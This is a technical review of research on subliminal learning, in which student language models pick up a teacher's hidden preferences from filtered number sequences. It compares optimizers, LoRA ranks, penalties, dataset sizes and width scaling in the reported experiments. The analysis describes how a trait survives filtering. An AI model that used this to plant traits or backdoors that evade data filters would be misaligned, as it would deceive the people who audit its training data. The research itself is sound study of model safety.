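Plain SGD is enough for transfer in digit networks, but researchers disagree about whether it is enough in language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* argues that the gradient's weak component along the trait direction accumulates only with an adaptive optimizer. The main student models were copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rank-8 LoRA, trained for two passes over 10,000 examples. Adam transferred the preference for cats but plain SGD did not, even when the researchers adjusted SGD's learning rate so that both reached a similar final training loss.

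The researchers think the cause is a small share of LoRA weights with unusually large gradients, which dominate the SGD updates. To test this, they recorded Adam's scales after one pass, kept them fixed, and used simplified versions in new SGD runs. Transfer occurred even when they froze the tenth of the weights with the largest gradients and used the same scale for all the others.

That result supports the diagnosis but weakens the claim that adaptation is necessary, because using a common scale for the remaining weights amounts to running plain SGD on 90 per cent of the adapter. It is also consistent with the step-size limit, since weights with very large gradients create large eigenvalues, which force a low learning rate and leave the weaker directions barely trained. Matching the training loss does not remove this difference, because two students can reach the same loss by learning different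 directions. The researchers say they have no principled explanation for why adaptive scaling is needed.

Other groups obtained transfer with SGD. Nief and colleagues found that SGD and Muon, another optimizer, worked about as well as AdamW, a common version of Adam, on Qwen2.5-7B. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) biased their teachers with a steering vector instead of a prompt, and obtained transfer with SGD in four language models after a search over training settings. Feng and colleagues and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also report transfer with SGD.

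| Experiment | Source of teacher's trait | Adam or AdamW rate | SGD rate | Transfer with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* | Prompt | 0.0001 | Adjusted to match Adam's loss | No |
| Nief and colleagues | Prompt | 0.0002 | Not stated in the text | Yes |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steering vector | 0.0002 to 0.0009 | 0.3 to 1 | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | Prompt | 0.0002 | 3 | With enough unique data |
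| *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* | Fine-tuning | Tuned | Several hundred times AdamW's | Yes |

SGD needs a much larger learning rate than Adam mostly because the two optimizers scale their updates differently. At each step, Adam moves a weight by up to roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, while SGD moves it by the learning rate times the gradient. If a typical gradient entry is 0.001, SGD needs a rate about 1,000 times Adam's to move the weight as far. A search over rates that suit Adam would therefore leave an SGD student almost unchanged. The best rate also varies with LoRA rank, so comparing ranks at a single rate can mislead.

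Some disagreements remain after tuning. In Feng and colleagues' comparison of optimizers over 4,500 steps at rank 8, SGD transferred the cat preference from 100,000 unique examples but not from 10,000 examples repeated 30 times, while AdamW succeeded on the repeated data. Nief and colleagues report transfer with SGD using datasets of 10,000 examples, but the researchers who argue for adaptive optimizers could not replicate that result. Differences between datasets may explain part of the conflict, because Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the numbers affected transfer much more than the training seed. Running both optimizers on the same released datasets, with a full sweep of learning rates, would test this explanation.

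### A comparison with all the weights

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* gives the most complete comparison, using Pythia-160M, a language model with about 160 million weights. One teacher preferred dogs and another preferred lions. Each student trained for 20 passes over 10,000 number sequences from its teacher, in batches of 8, for a total of 25,000 steps. The optimizer was either AdamW or SGD without momentum, and it updated either a rank-8 LoRA adapter or all the weights.

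For each of the four combinations, they swept the learning rate from values that barely changed the model to values that badly damaged it. They used three seeds per rate and, for every student, trained a control the same way on the untuned model's numbers. Transfer was the student's probability of naming the animal minus the control's. They chose the best rate on one set of prompts and measured transfer on another.

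| Weights updated | AdamW | Plain SGD |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | Transfer for both animals | At least as strong as AdamW |
| All weights | No transfer at any of eight rates | Transfer, weaker than with LoRA, especially for lions |

The experiment clips gradients, which shortens a step when the whole gradient is too long. Clipping does not change the step's direction or rescale weights separately, so the SGD result is still strong evidence that an adaptive optimizer is not needed. The experiment covers only one small model and two teachers.

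Insufficient training cannot explain why AdamW failed when all weights were trained. The researchers measured damage to ordinary language modelling by the cross-entropy loss on the Pile, a large collection of general text. At a learning rate of 0.000005, AdamW raised this loss at least as much as SGD did at its best rate, so it changed the model, but it did not move it toward the trait.

The sign-step example suggests a reason. When all the weights are trained, many have gradients that are mostly noise. SGD barely moves such a weight if its gradients are small, but Adam rescales them and can move the weight as far as one with a useful gradient. Across 160 million weights, this random movement could swamp a weak signal. LoRA trains far fewer weights, so Adam has fewer to disturb. The experiment does not test this explanation. If it is correct, Adam should succeed with all the weights when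 the teacher's signal is strong enough. This fits Morgulis and Hewitt's results, in which steered teachers passed on their traits under full fine-tuning with Adam at a learning rate of 0.00002.

In the Pythia experiment, students that acquired the trait at the best learning rates also became worse at predicting text. Their cross-entropy on the Pile rose by roughly 1 to 4 nats during training, more than in their controls. An increase of 1 nat means that the model gives the correct next token about 2.7 times less probability, on geometric average. One of the five SGD students trained on all weights to prefer dogs did no better than a model that predicts tokens from their overall frequencies alone. These students had moved far from their starting weights, and the linear step-size limit and the one-step guarantee do not necessarily hold at that distance.

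## Network width, output heads and feature learning

The network's width, the number of units in each hidden layer, partly determines how far the weights have to move. Very wide networks can train lazily, but only under one of the two standard ways of widening them. Greater width also weakens the connection between the imitated outputs and the other outputs.

### Two ways to widen a network

Consider a network with one hidden layer of $d$ units,

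$$f(x)=s\sum_{i=1}^{d}a_i\,\sigma(w_i^\top x),$$

where $w_i$ holds the incoming weights of unit $i$, $a_i$ is its output weight, $\sigma$ is the activation function and $s$ is a fixed factor. All weights start as independent random numbers of about size 1.

The NTK scaling sets $s=1/\sqrt d$. The slope of the output with respect to a hidden weight is then about $1/\sqrt d$, so training at a constant learning rate moves each weight by about $1/\sqrt d$. Each unit's movement changes the output by about $1/d$, and the $d$ contributions add up to a change whose size does not depend on $d$. In the limit of infinite width, the hidden activations do not change during training and the Jacobian keeps its starting value. Jacot and colleagues proved this in 2018, and Lee and colleagues' formula for the whole course of training relies on it.

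The starting kernel also becomes predictable, because it averages over more and more random units. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves this for one hidden layer if the activation function and its slope grow at most linearly. Two infinitely wide networks with different random starting weights therefore have the same kernel.

The feature-learning scaling sets $s=1/d$ and raises the learning rate in proportion to $d$. Each slope is only about $1/d$, so the hidden weights must move by an amount that does not shrink as the network widens. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) contrasts this limit, also called the mean-field limit, with the NTK limit. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out a feature-learning limit for deep networks in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020). The hidden layers keep changing how they represent their inputs even at infinite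 width.

| | NTK scaling | Feature-learning scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Factor $s$ | $1/\sqrt d$ | $1/d$ |
| Learning rate | Constant | Proportional to $d$ |
| Movement of each hidden weight | About $1/\sqrt d$ | Does not shrink with $d$ |
| Jacobian at infinite width | Fixed | Changes during training |

### The chained kernel

An output head is the set of weights that connects the last hidden layer to one group of outputs. The digit network has a digit head, $W_z$, and an auxiliary head, $W_h$. Both act on the same activations $g(x)$:

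$$z(x)=W_z\,g(x),\qquad h(x)=W_h\,g(x).$$

Li and colleagues use this structure to work out how imitating one group of outputs changes the other. Let $J_g(x)$ be the Jacobian of the activations with respect to the weights below the heads, and let $K_g(x,x')=J_g(x)J_g(x')^\top$, a $d\times d$ matrix. Suppose the teacher takes one step on a digit image $x$, and the student then takes one step on a noise image $x'$.

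1. Let $e$ be the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its digit scores. The teacher's step changes its activations on the noise image by $-\eta_T K_g(x',x)W_z^\top e$.
2. The auxiliary head converts this into a change of $-\eta_T W_hK_g(x',x)W_z^\top e$ in the teacher's auxiliary outputs.
3. The student has not yet made this change, so its squared-loss step moves its activations on the digit image by $\eta K_g(x,x')W_h^\top$ times that amount.
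4. The student's digit head converts the new activations into new scores:

$$\Delta z(x)\approx-\eta\,\eta_T\,W_zK_g(x,x')\,W_h^\top W_h\,K_g(x',x)W_z^\top e.$$

Li and colleagues call the product in front of $e$ a chained kernel, because it leads from the digit scores to the auxiliary outputs and back. It equals $MM^\top$ with $M=W_zK_g(x,x')W_h^\top$, and their guarantee for a single image relies on this form. The two heads share no weights, so the whole effect passes through the layers below them.

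With $m$ auxiliary outputs, the factor $W_h^\top W_h$ has rank at most $m$, so a single noise image gives the student no information about changes in activation perpendicular to all $m$ rows of $W_h$. Li and colleagues treat this limit as a bottleneck on the transfer as a whole.

This limit need not hold over a whole run if the student trains on many images, because each noise image has its own $K_g(x,x')$, and a sum of many matrices of rank $m$ can have a much higher rank. Brockers and colleagues' student with a single auxiliary output could not have reached 83 per cent if the limit had held throughout. The limit does apply to the whole run if the hidden layer is linear, because $K_g(x,x')$ is then a scalar multiple of the identity matrix, and every image reveals the same $m$ directions.

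### Freezing parts of the student

Li and colleagues tested the role of the shared layer by freezing parts of their digit student.

| Weights that imitation could change | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Hidden layer and auxiliary head | 75.16% |
| Hidden layer only | 73.11% |
| Auxiliary head only | 8.37% |
| None | 8.37% |

The last two results had to be identical, because the digit scores depend only on the hidden layer and the digit head, and neither changed in either student. Their agreement is therefore more a check of the code than a test of the theory. The second row is more informative, because it shows that changes in the hidden layer alone account for nearly all of the transfer. Li and colleagues give only one figure for each condition, so the two-point difference between the first two rows is weak evidence of a real effect.

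They also varied the number of auxiliary outputs from 1 to 100, with three random seeds for each setting. One series used squared error on Gaussian noise, and the other used KL divergence on uniform noise. In both, accuracy rose steeply at first, levelled off between 5 and 10 outputs, and ended at about 83 per cent. In the KL series, a student with one auxiliary output has nothing to learn from, because softmax turns a single output into a probability of 1 whatever its value. This accounts for part of the rise in that series.

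Li and colleagues conclude that digit classification depends on only a few directions in the hidden layer. They attribute the remaining gap between the student's accuracy and the teacher's 96 per cent to a drifting Jacobian and interference between images, and they call it inevitable. But the student also lacks the teacher's trained digit head, which could explain some of the gap. The gap also doesn't seem inevitable, since Brockers and colleagues' students came close to their teacher's accuracy as the number of auxiliary outputs grew. Those networks were larger, but they also shared an initialization with their teacher.

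### Outputs decouple as width grows

The chained kernel depends on random numbers that tend to cancel in a wide network. With one hidden layer, $K_g(x,x')$ is diagonal because each hidden unit has its own incoming weights. Write $D_i$ for its entries, $v_i$ for the weights from the hidden units to one digit output, and $u_i$ for the weights to one auxiliary output. Under the NTK scaling, with the factor $s$ absorbed into the weights, $v_i$ and $u_i$ have mean 0 and variance $1/d$. The hidden layer's contribution to the kernel is then

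$$\sum_i u_i^2D_i\ \text{ within the auxiliary output},\qquad \sum_i v_iu_iD_i\ \text{ between the two outputs}.$$

If the $D_i$ are positive, every term of the first sum is positive, so the sum stays near the average of $D_i$. The terms of the second sum have random signs, so that sum is only about $1/\sqrt d$ as large, which is a tenth for 100 units and a hundredth for 10,000. It vanishes at infinite width. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) states the general result that the limiting kernel for two inputs is a single number times the identity matrix over outputs.

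So in the NTK limit, a student that imitates a fixed number of auxiliary outputs on a fixed set of noise images learns nothing about digits. At finite width, we can estimate how much it does learn, most simply for a linear hidden layer.

- The gradient of the digit loss reaches the hidden weights through the digit head. A lazy teacher therefore changes its hidden weights by $W_z^\top B$, where $B$ is a matrix that depends on the training data.
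- If the noise images span the whole input space, fully trained imitation recovers $PW_z^\top B$, where $P$ is the projection onto the $m$ rows of the auxiliary head.
- The teacher's hidden weights change its digit scores by $W_zW_z^\top Bx$, and the student's change them by $W_zPW_z^\top Bx$.

The rows of $W_h$ are random and independent of $W_z$, so the projection $P$ keeps, on average, a fraction $m/d$ of the squared length of each row of $W_z$. The student recovers about that fraction of the teacher's change. With 10 auxiliary outputs, the fraction is 4 per cent for 256 hidden units and 0.1 per cent for 10,000.

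Brockers and colleagues derive the same fraction for students whose hidden layers start from new random weights. The version for a lazy student with a shared start is an inference from output decoupling, not a published theorem, and it covers only changes that reach the digit scores through the hidden layer.

With ReLU units, the share still falls as $1/d$ for a fixed set of noise images. The kernel between digit and auxiliary outputs enters once through the teacher's step and once through the student's, each time contributing a factor of about $1/\sqrt d$. The effects of the $m$ outputs add up, so the share scales roughly as $m/d$. But the constant in front of $m/d$ rises with the number of images, since new images activate new sets of units, so enough noise images can lift the share well above $m/d$.

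Feature learning doesn't prevent the decoupling when the heads are independent and random, even though it changes the hidden activations substantially at any width. Under the feature-learning scaling, an auxiliary output is the average of $u_ig_i(x)$ over the hidden units. The teacher's training never uses the auxiliary weights $u_i$, so their signs are unrelated to the changes in activation. The change in the auxiliary output therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$, while the change in the teacher's digit scores doesn't shrink with width. The student's small correction has a similarly weak effect on its digit scores, which again gives a share of order $m/d$. This too is an inference, for one hidden layer and a fixed set of images.

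### Why accuracy can survive a small share

Accuracy on digits depends only on which score is highest, so greatly shrinking all the score changes by the same factor need not alter any answer. Suppose the teacher's training raises the correct digit's score by 10 relative to the others. A student that acquires 4 per cent of this change raises it by 0.4. If the student's random starting scores differ by only 0.1, it still gives the right answer. A student that acquires 0.1 per cent raises it by only 0.01, so its answer depends on the starting scores.

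The projection also mixes the digits' scores, so raising the score for a seven slightly changes the others. For random heads, the change in any one other score is typically $\sqrt m/d$ of the teacher's change, so the intended effect is larger by a factor of $\sqrt m$. The two are about equal with one auxiliary output, and the intended effect is about three times as large with ten. This would explain why the accuracy of Li and colleagues' students levelled off at 5 to 10 outputs, although the estimated share keeps growing in proportion to $m$.

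Accuracy can therefore make the recovered function look more complete than it is. If the correct digit's score is 0.4 above nine equal rivals, softmax gives it a probability of only 14 per cent. Choosing the highest score is right every time, but sampling from these probabilities would be right about one time in seven. Researchers usually test language models by sampling, so they are more likely to notice when a model has recovered only a small share of the function.

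### When the last layer becomes very wide

Brockers and colleagues varied the width of the last hidden layer from 1 to 10,000 units in both teacher and student, which had the same design and all the same starting weights. As width increased, the teacher's accuracy soon levelled off, while the student's rose at first but collapsed at large widths. Sharing all starting weights is therefore not enough for transfer, even between networks of the same design.

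The collapse occurred as the output heads drifted from their starting values. Brockers and colleagues repeated the sweep with one or both heads frozen to see which mattered more.

| Frozen heads | Student accuracy at large widths |
|---|---|
| None | Collapses |
| Digit head | Still collapses |
| Auxiliary head | Falls much more slowly |
| Both | Falls later and less, but still falls |

They attribute the drift of the auxiliary head to noise in its gradient. If one of the head's rows moves away from the teacher's, the gradient pulls it back with a strength proportional to the number of noise images, $N$. But the student's activations also differ from the teacher's, which causes errors that the row cannot correct and that push it in random directions with a strength proportional to $\sqrt{dN}$. The ratio of this random push to the pull scales as $\sqrt{d/N}$, so a wider layer needs more images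 to average out the noise. Once the row has turned, it also misdirects what the hidden layers learn.

The student keeps the starting version of the digit head, but at moderate widths this does little harm. Early in the teacher's training, the activations for different digits overlap, so the head receives no consistent gradient. The activations do receive one, because the loss pushes each image's activations toward the head's row for the correct digit. By the time the activations for different digits have separated, the rows mostly grow longer without changing direction. The teacher's features therefore develop in directions that the starting head can already use to classify digits.

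When a layer is very wide, the teacher can rely more on its digit head. Brockers and colleagues froze all the hidden layers at random weights and trained only this head, and accuracy rose with width. Random features in a wide layer already separate the digits fairly well, so the hidden layers have less to learn, and the student cannot copy what the head has learned.

This sweep makes the network very wide but does not test the NTK limit. In that limit, the weights move less relative to their size as width grows, but here the teacher's digit head and the student's auxiliary head both moved more. Brockers and colleagues used PyTorch's default initialization, which makes the head's weights smaller as the layer widens but does not reduce the output's gradient with respect to them. Unless the learning rate falls as the layer widens, the heads therefore move farther relative to their size.

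The same scaling suggests another reason freezing the auxiliary head helps. The head's contribution to the kernel is the inner product of two activation vectors, which grows in proportion to $d$, while the hidden layers' contribution stays roughly constant. In a wide network, a student trained by gradient descent would therefore match the auxiliary outputs mainly by adjusting the auxiliary head, which does not change its digit scores. A rough estimate for these starting weights is that the two contributions are equal at about 1,000 units. With Adam, the balance would shift more slowly as width increases. Lowering the head's learning rate in proportion to $1/d$ would test this explanation, because it removes the imbalance without freezing the head.

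When both heads are frozen, a drop remains. Brockers and colleagues attribute it to the hidden representation but do not give a mechanism. The $m/d$ estimate suggests that the 10 auxiliary outputs they used at every width reflected a smaller share of the changes in wider layers. If this is the cause, the remaining drop should largely disappear when the number of auxiliary outputs grows in proportion to the width.

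They also found a dip in accuracy where the width equals the number of auxiliary outputs. The dip stayed at that width when they switched to a dataset with 47 classes of handwritten characters, so the number of classes does not cause it. They suggest that the rows of the auxiliary head are no longer nearly perpendicular at that width. This fits the known tendency of square random matrices to have some very small singular values, which would make the student learn a few directions extremely slowly.

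### Is fine-tuning lazy?

A pretrained language model already represents its inputs well, unlike a randomly initialized digit network, so fine-tuning might change its Jacobian much less. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this on RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class and drew five training sets for each.

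They looked for what they call kernel behaviour, and set three thresholds by hand:

- A classifier built from the kernel at the pretrained weights reaches at least 90 per cent of the performance of fine-tuning.
- The linearized model, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, achieves at least half of the improvement that fine-tuning does.
- The average relative distance between the kernel's entries before and after fine-tuning is below 2.

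Eight of the 14 tasks met these conditions consistently, but the thresholds are generous. A task can pass even if the linearized model misses half the improvement and the kernel's entries change by more than their original size. The result shows that a linear description is often useful for these tasks, but not that it would predict a small side effect accurately.

How closely the kernel classifier matched fine-tuning depended heavily on the wording of the task. It usually came close when the prompt turned the task into a natural sentence with a missing word. With 16 examples per class, it scored 88.3 per cent on film-review sentiment, against 89.0 for fine-tuning. On sorting questions by type, where the prompt was just a colon, it scored 56.0, against 80.3 for fine-tuning.

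Malladi and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning a pretrained model becomes lazy as width grows, if the model's error on the prompted task before fine-tuning goes to zero and the architecture meets some further conditions. This happens because the model then needs very little change to fit the task. Their analysis also covers early training with Adam, where the kernel uses the signs of the gradients.

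Number sequences may approximately meet the main assumption, since the untuned student can already continue them in the right format and differs only slightly from its teacher. That would favour lazy training at first, but would not guarantee it over a long run or at a high learning rate. In Malladi and colleagues' news-classification task, the kernel classifier did well, but fine-tuning with Adam was still not lazy. They think the learning rate with the best accuracy was too high for lazy training.

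More recent measurements differ on how lazy fine-tuning is. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) compared kernel matrices before and during fine-tuning of Llama3-8B-Instruct on financial sentiment. At learning rates of 0.0002 and 0.002, the kernel's cosine similarity to the starting kernel stayed at about 0.998 to 0.999 for 50 passes over the data. Training diverged at a learning rate of 0.02.

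Even with such a high similarity, the kernel may have changed in important ways, because a few large eigenvalues can dominate the cosine. In the earlier example, the kernel has one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of 1. Setting 40 of the small ones to zero would make 40 directions impossible to learn, yet the cosine would still be 0.998. If the trait depends on weak directions, its part of the kernel could change substantially with little effect on the cosine. The cosine also ignores any change in the kernel's overall size.

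In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) compared predictions instead of kernels. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA and trained a linearized version alongside it. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.54 on film-review sentiment and 0.21 on judging whether sentences are grammatical. For comparison, a fully confident answer to a two-way question has a divergence of 0.69 from an even guess, so ordinary fine-tuning was far from linear on the sentiment task.

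Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights brought the two models closer. On film reviews, the strongest penalty reduced the weight distance from 2.52 to 0.29, but the divergence between the models fell only to 0.32, so staying near the pretrained weights did not ensure a close match to the linearized model.

These measurements come from classification tasks with correct answers. For subliminal learning, we would need to know whether the part of the kernel that links number sequences to animal names stays fixed. That part may be a tiny fraction of the kernel, so an overall measure could easily miss a change in it.

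### Larger language models

In the one case where researchers varied language model size systematically, Madl measured how strongly students picked up a teacher's preference for a particular word when their training loss left that word out. The leakage did not fade with size in any of three model families, whose largest model had almost 7 billion weights, and it grew in the Pythia family. If outputs decoupled in language models as they do in wide random networks, subliminal learning should fade as the models grow. However, the trait was very simple, and larger models are also more capable, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of width.

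Decoupling depends on independent random heads, but a language model's output weights are not independent after training. If the output weights for two tokens have a correlation of $\rho$, the sum $\sum_i v_iu_iD_i$ averages about $\rho$ times the kernel within one output, and this average does not shrink with width. Words with related meanings tend to have similar output weights, so training on one can still affect another in a very wide model. Madl gives a similar explanation.

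Li and colleagues argue instead from the size of the vocabulary. A language model has far more tokens than dimensions in its last hidden layer, so its output head can have full rank. They then treat $W_h^\top W_h$ as nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, which would weight every direction equally. This approximation assumes that the rows of $W_h$ are random and independent, and correlated rows would weight some directions more than others. A student trained on hard labels also never receives the scores for the whole vocabulary.

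Their experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives more direct evidence about the bottleneck. The last hidden layer has 3,584 dimensions, and the student copied the cat-biased teacher's activations on only $k$ of them, chosen at random. The teacher named the cat in 90.1 per cent of its answers, compared with about 3 per cent for an unbiased model.

| Dimensions copied | Share of hidden layer | Student's cat answers |
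|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | About 6% |
| 2 to 5 | 0.06% to 0.14% | 50% to 63% |
| 500 | 14% | About 88% |

A lazy network with random heads would recover roughly the share in the middle column from a fixed set of inputs. A share that small could hardly produce a cat preference of 50 per cent. The student trained on many token positions, however, which would raise the share. Pretraining also links the dimensions of the hidden layer, so two of them can reveal a change that affects thousands. The experiment used two random seeds and gave the student exact activation values, which carry much more information than the sampled numbers in the standard experiment.

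## Low-rank updates, penalties and the amount of data

A student that sees only sampled numbers gets much less information about its teacher than one that copies exact activations. Many weight changes fit its data about equally well, and only some of them make it name cats. Low-rank updates, penalties on the size of the update and more distinct examples all narrow the choice among these changes. Feng and colleagues found that each can strengthen subliminal learning, even though other researchers have proposed a penalty as protection against it.

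### How each choice narrows the solutions

LoRA keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a rank-1 adapter on all attention and feed-forward matrices has about 2.5 million trainable parameters, and a rank-256 adapter has about 650 million. Full fine-tuning changes more than 7 billion.

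Such a restriction improves transfer if it permits the teacher's change and rules out other changes that fit the data, as the two-weight network shows. Every point on the line $a+b=2$ fits the data, and unrestricted gradient descent ends at $(1,1)$ instead of the teacher's $(3,-1)$. A student that can move only along $(3,-1)$ reaches the teacher exactly, because no other point in that direction fits the data. A student that can change only $a$ ends at $(2,0)$ and misses the teacher's change in $b$.

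A preference for an animal may well meet this condition even at rank 1. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* argues that the teacher's prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations. A rank-1 update adds $u\,(v^\top x)$, a multiple of the vector $u$, to a layer's output. If $v^\top x$ is roughly the same for every token, the update adds roughly the same vector at every token.

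In the linearized model, a penalty on the squared length of the student's displacement multiplies its movement along each eigenvector by $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty. If the student copies exact outputs, this only shortens its movement. Copying sampled tokens also adds a random error of about $1/\sqrt{N\lambda_i}$ along eigenvector $i$ after $N$ tokens, where $\lambda_i$ is now an average per token.

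Suppose the teacher moved by 1 in each of two directions, with eigenvalues 0.01 and 0.00001. After 10,000 tokens, the student's error is 0.1 in the first direction and 3.2 in the second, so what it learns in the second is mostly noise. A penalty of 0.001 keeps 91 per cent of the movement in the first direction and 1 per cent in the second. *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* (Hu, Li and Yu, 2019) proves a related result for very wide networks, that penalizing distance from the starting weights guarantees a level of accuracy on clean data even when some training labels are wrong, whatever the network's size.

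More distinct examples narrow the solutions in both ways, since they add constraints and average out sampling noise. Repeating old examples does neither.

### The inverted U

Nief and colleagues reported in June 2026 that transfer rises and then falls as LoRA rank increases. They trained students on 10,000 number sequences for three passes, with $\alpha=r$ and a learning rate of 0.0002 at every rank. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the teacher's animal.

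| Animal | Untuned model | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 15.4 | 39.0 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.2 | 20.8 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.6 | 10.9 | 21.4 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 10.3 | 22.8 | 35.3 | 71.9 | 6.5 |

Full fine-tuning transferred none of these preferences, so Nief and colleagues called subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA fine-tuning. They suggest that a student could match the teacher's numbers by learning only which digits are likely. At some ranks, LoRA instead learns a change that produces those digits and also affects the student's favourite animal.

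That interpretation fits the high ranks, where the data leave many directions unconstrained. It is less convincing for ranks 1 and 2. If a fixed vector is enough to create the preference, even the smallest adapter should be able to learn it.

### Why low ranks need a higher learning rate

The weak transfer at low ranks came from the shared learning rate. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) worked out how the best learning rate depends on rank. It analysed one layer with $n$ inputs, using sign steps as a simplified version of Adam. In the usual set-up, $A$ starts with random values and $B$ starts at zero. With $\alpha=r$, the factor in front of $BA$ is 1.

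1. Each step changes every entry of $A$ by $\eta$. These changes add up over the $n$ inputs, so the entries of $Ax$ grow to about $\eta n$.
2. Each step also changes every entry of $B$ by $\eta$. Summed over the $r$ columns, this changes the layer's output by about $\eta r\cdot\eta n=\eta^2nr$.
3. To keep this change at a fixed size, $\eta$ has to be proportional to $1/\sqrt{nr}$.

If the best learning rate for rank 8 is 0.0002, the best rate is almost three times as high for rank 1 and less than a fifth as high for rank 256. Using a single rate for every rank therefore undertrains the lowest ranks. The problem largely disappears if $\alpha$ stays constant as the rank changes, because the best rate is then about the same at every rank.

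Feng and colleagues reproduced the inverted U with a shared learning rate, then tuned the rate separately for each rank. On the same 10,000 examples, the lowest ranks now transferred the cat preference most strongly, so the rising half of the curve disappeared. Transfer still fell at high ranks. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026), an earlier forum post by the same group, reports that at rank 256 and under full fine-tuning, every learning rate left the student at the level of the model before fine-tuning.

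With 25,800 examples, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose from 1 to 256. A rank-1 student named the cat in 87 per cent of its answers, while a fully fine-tuned student did so in 3 per cent. Transfer declined this way for cats, owls, dogs and dolphins, although Nief and colleagues had found no transfer for dolphins at any rank.

Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer, provided that at least 90 per cent of the student's answers were ordinary prose. Someone training a model for practical use would more likely choose the one with the lowest loss on held-out number sequences. Under that rule, transfer still fell as rank rose for cats and dolphins, but owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank. The 87 per cent is therefore what a low-rank student can acquire, and ordinary tuning might produce much less.

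The decline also depends on the teacher. When Feng and colleagues biased the teacher with a steering vector, as Morgulis and Hewitt had done, transfer was about equal across ranks 1 to 256 with only 10,000 examples. Full fine-tuning also worked, though less well for cats and owls. This would make sense if a steered teacher leaves a stronger signal in its numbers, since the student could then separate it from noise more easily.

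### Penalties at high rank

If low rank helps by narrowing the set of possible solutions, a penalty should help a high-rank student in the same way. Feng and colleagues tested this at ranks 128 and 256 with 10,000 examples, where students otherwise barely acquired the cat preference. After each Adam step, their L2 penalty shrank every entry of $A$ and $B$ by the same percentage, between 0.05 and 20 per cent at the full learning rate, depending on the setting. Their L1 penalty subtracted a fixed amount from each entry's size and set the smallest entries to zero.

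| Student | Penalty | Effective rank of the update | Cat answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 8 | None | 4.3 | 62% |
| Rank 128 | None | 36.6 | 0% |
| Rank 128 | L1 | 21.0 | 80% |
| Rank 128 | L2 | 1.4 | 78% |
| Rank 256 | L1 | 44.8 | 71% |
| Rank 256 | L2 | 1.6 | 79% |

The effective rank is roughly the number of directions the update is spread over. Each row is a single run, but runs with two more seeds for each of these penalties also showed strong transfer.

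The L2 penalty reduced the update to little more than one direction because it acted on $A$ and $B$ separately. For a given product $BA$, the smallest value of $\tfrac12(\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2)$ is the sum of the product's singular values, which measure its size in each direction. An update with singular values 3 and 4 has a minimum penalty of 7, while an update with the single singular value 5 has a minimum penalty of 5, though both have the same overall length. The penalty therefore favours updates that use few directions.

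By contrast, a penalty on the distance between all the weights and their starting values is the same for both updates. This may explain why penalties had little effect under full fine-tuning in a related experiment called phantom transfer. In that experiment, the teacher answers ordinary instructions, and filters remove every answer that refers to its favourite subject. For a teacher that favoured Catholicism, an L2 penalty raised transfer at rank 256 from 26 to 52 per cent and lowered the effective rank from 9.0 to 1.1. Under full fine-tuning, it raised transfer only from 14 to 21 per cent, and the effective rank stayed above 1,000.

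The trait can transfer without a low-rank update. The update's effective rank was 44.8 in the rank-256 student with the L1 penalty, and 1,938 in a fully fine-tuned student that learned to prefer owls from a million examples. Even in the fully fine-tuned student, the trait was concentrated in the update's strongest directions. When Feng and colleagues kept only the strongest direction of each updated matrix and scaled it up to the length of the full update, the student still named the owl in 52 per cent of its answers, compared with 86 per cent with the full update.

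### How much data full fine-tuning needs

With 10,000 distinct examples, LoRA students at rank 32 and above barely acquired the cat preference. Students at every rank that Feng and colleagues tested acquired it strongly with 500,000 examples, as did a fully fine-tuned student. A fully fine-tuned student needed a million examples to acquire the preference for dogs. Subliminal learning therefore also occurs without LoRA, although LoRA makes it possible with far less data.

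Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found a similarly small effect of rank in a different model. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which handles images and text, on 100,000 number sequences. The log-probability of the teacher's favourite animal or colour rose by 3.87 nats at rank 8 and by 3.42 at rank 256. Fully fine-tuned students of a teacher that favoured cats also made an attached image generator draw cats more often.

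Even if none of a student's sampled answers show the trait after full fine-tuning, the student may still have learned something about it, because sampling can hide a weak preference. In one full fine-tuning run in the forum post, the student almost never named the cat during the first thousand steps, but the probability of "cat" rose smoothly throughout. The sampling settings discarded unlikely words, so the rise didn't show in the answers until the probability crossed a threshold.

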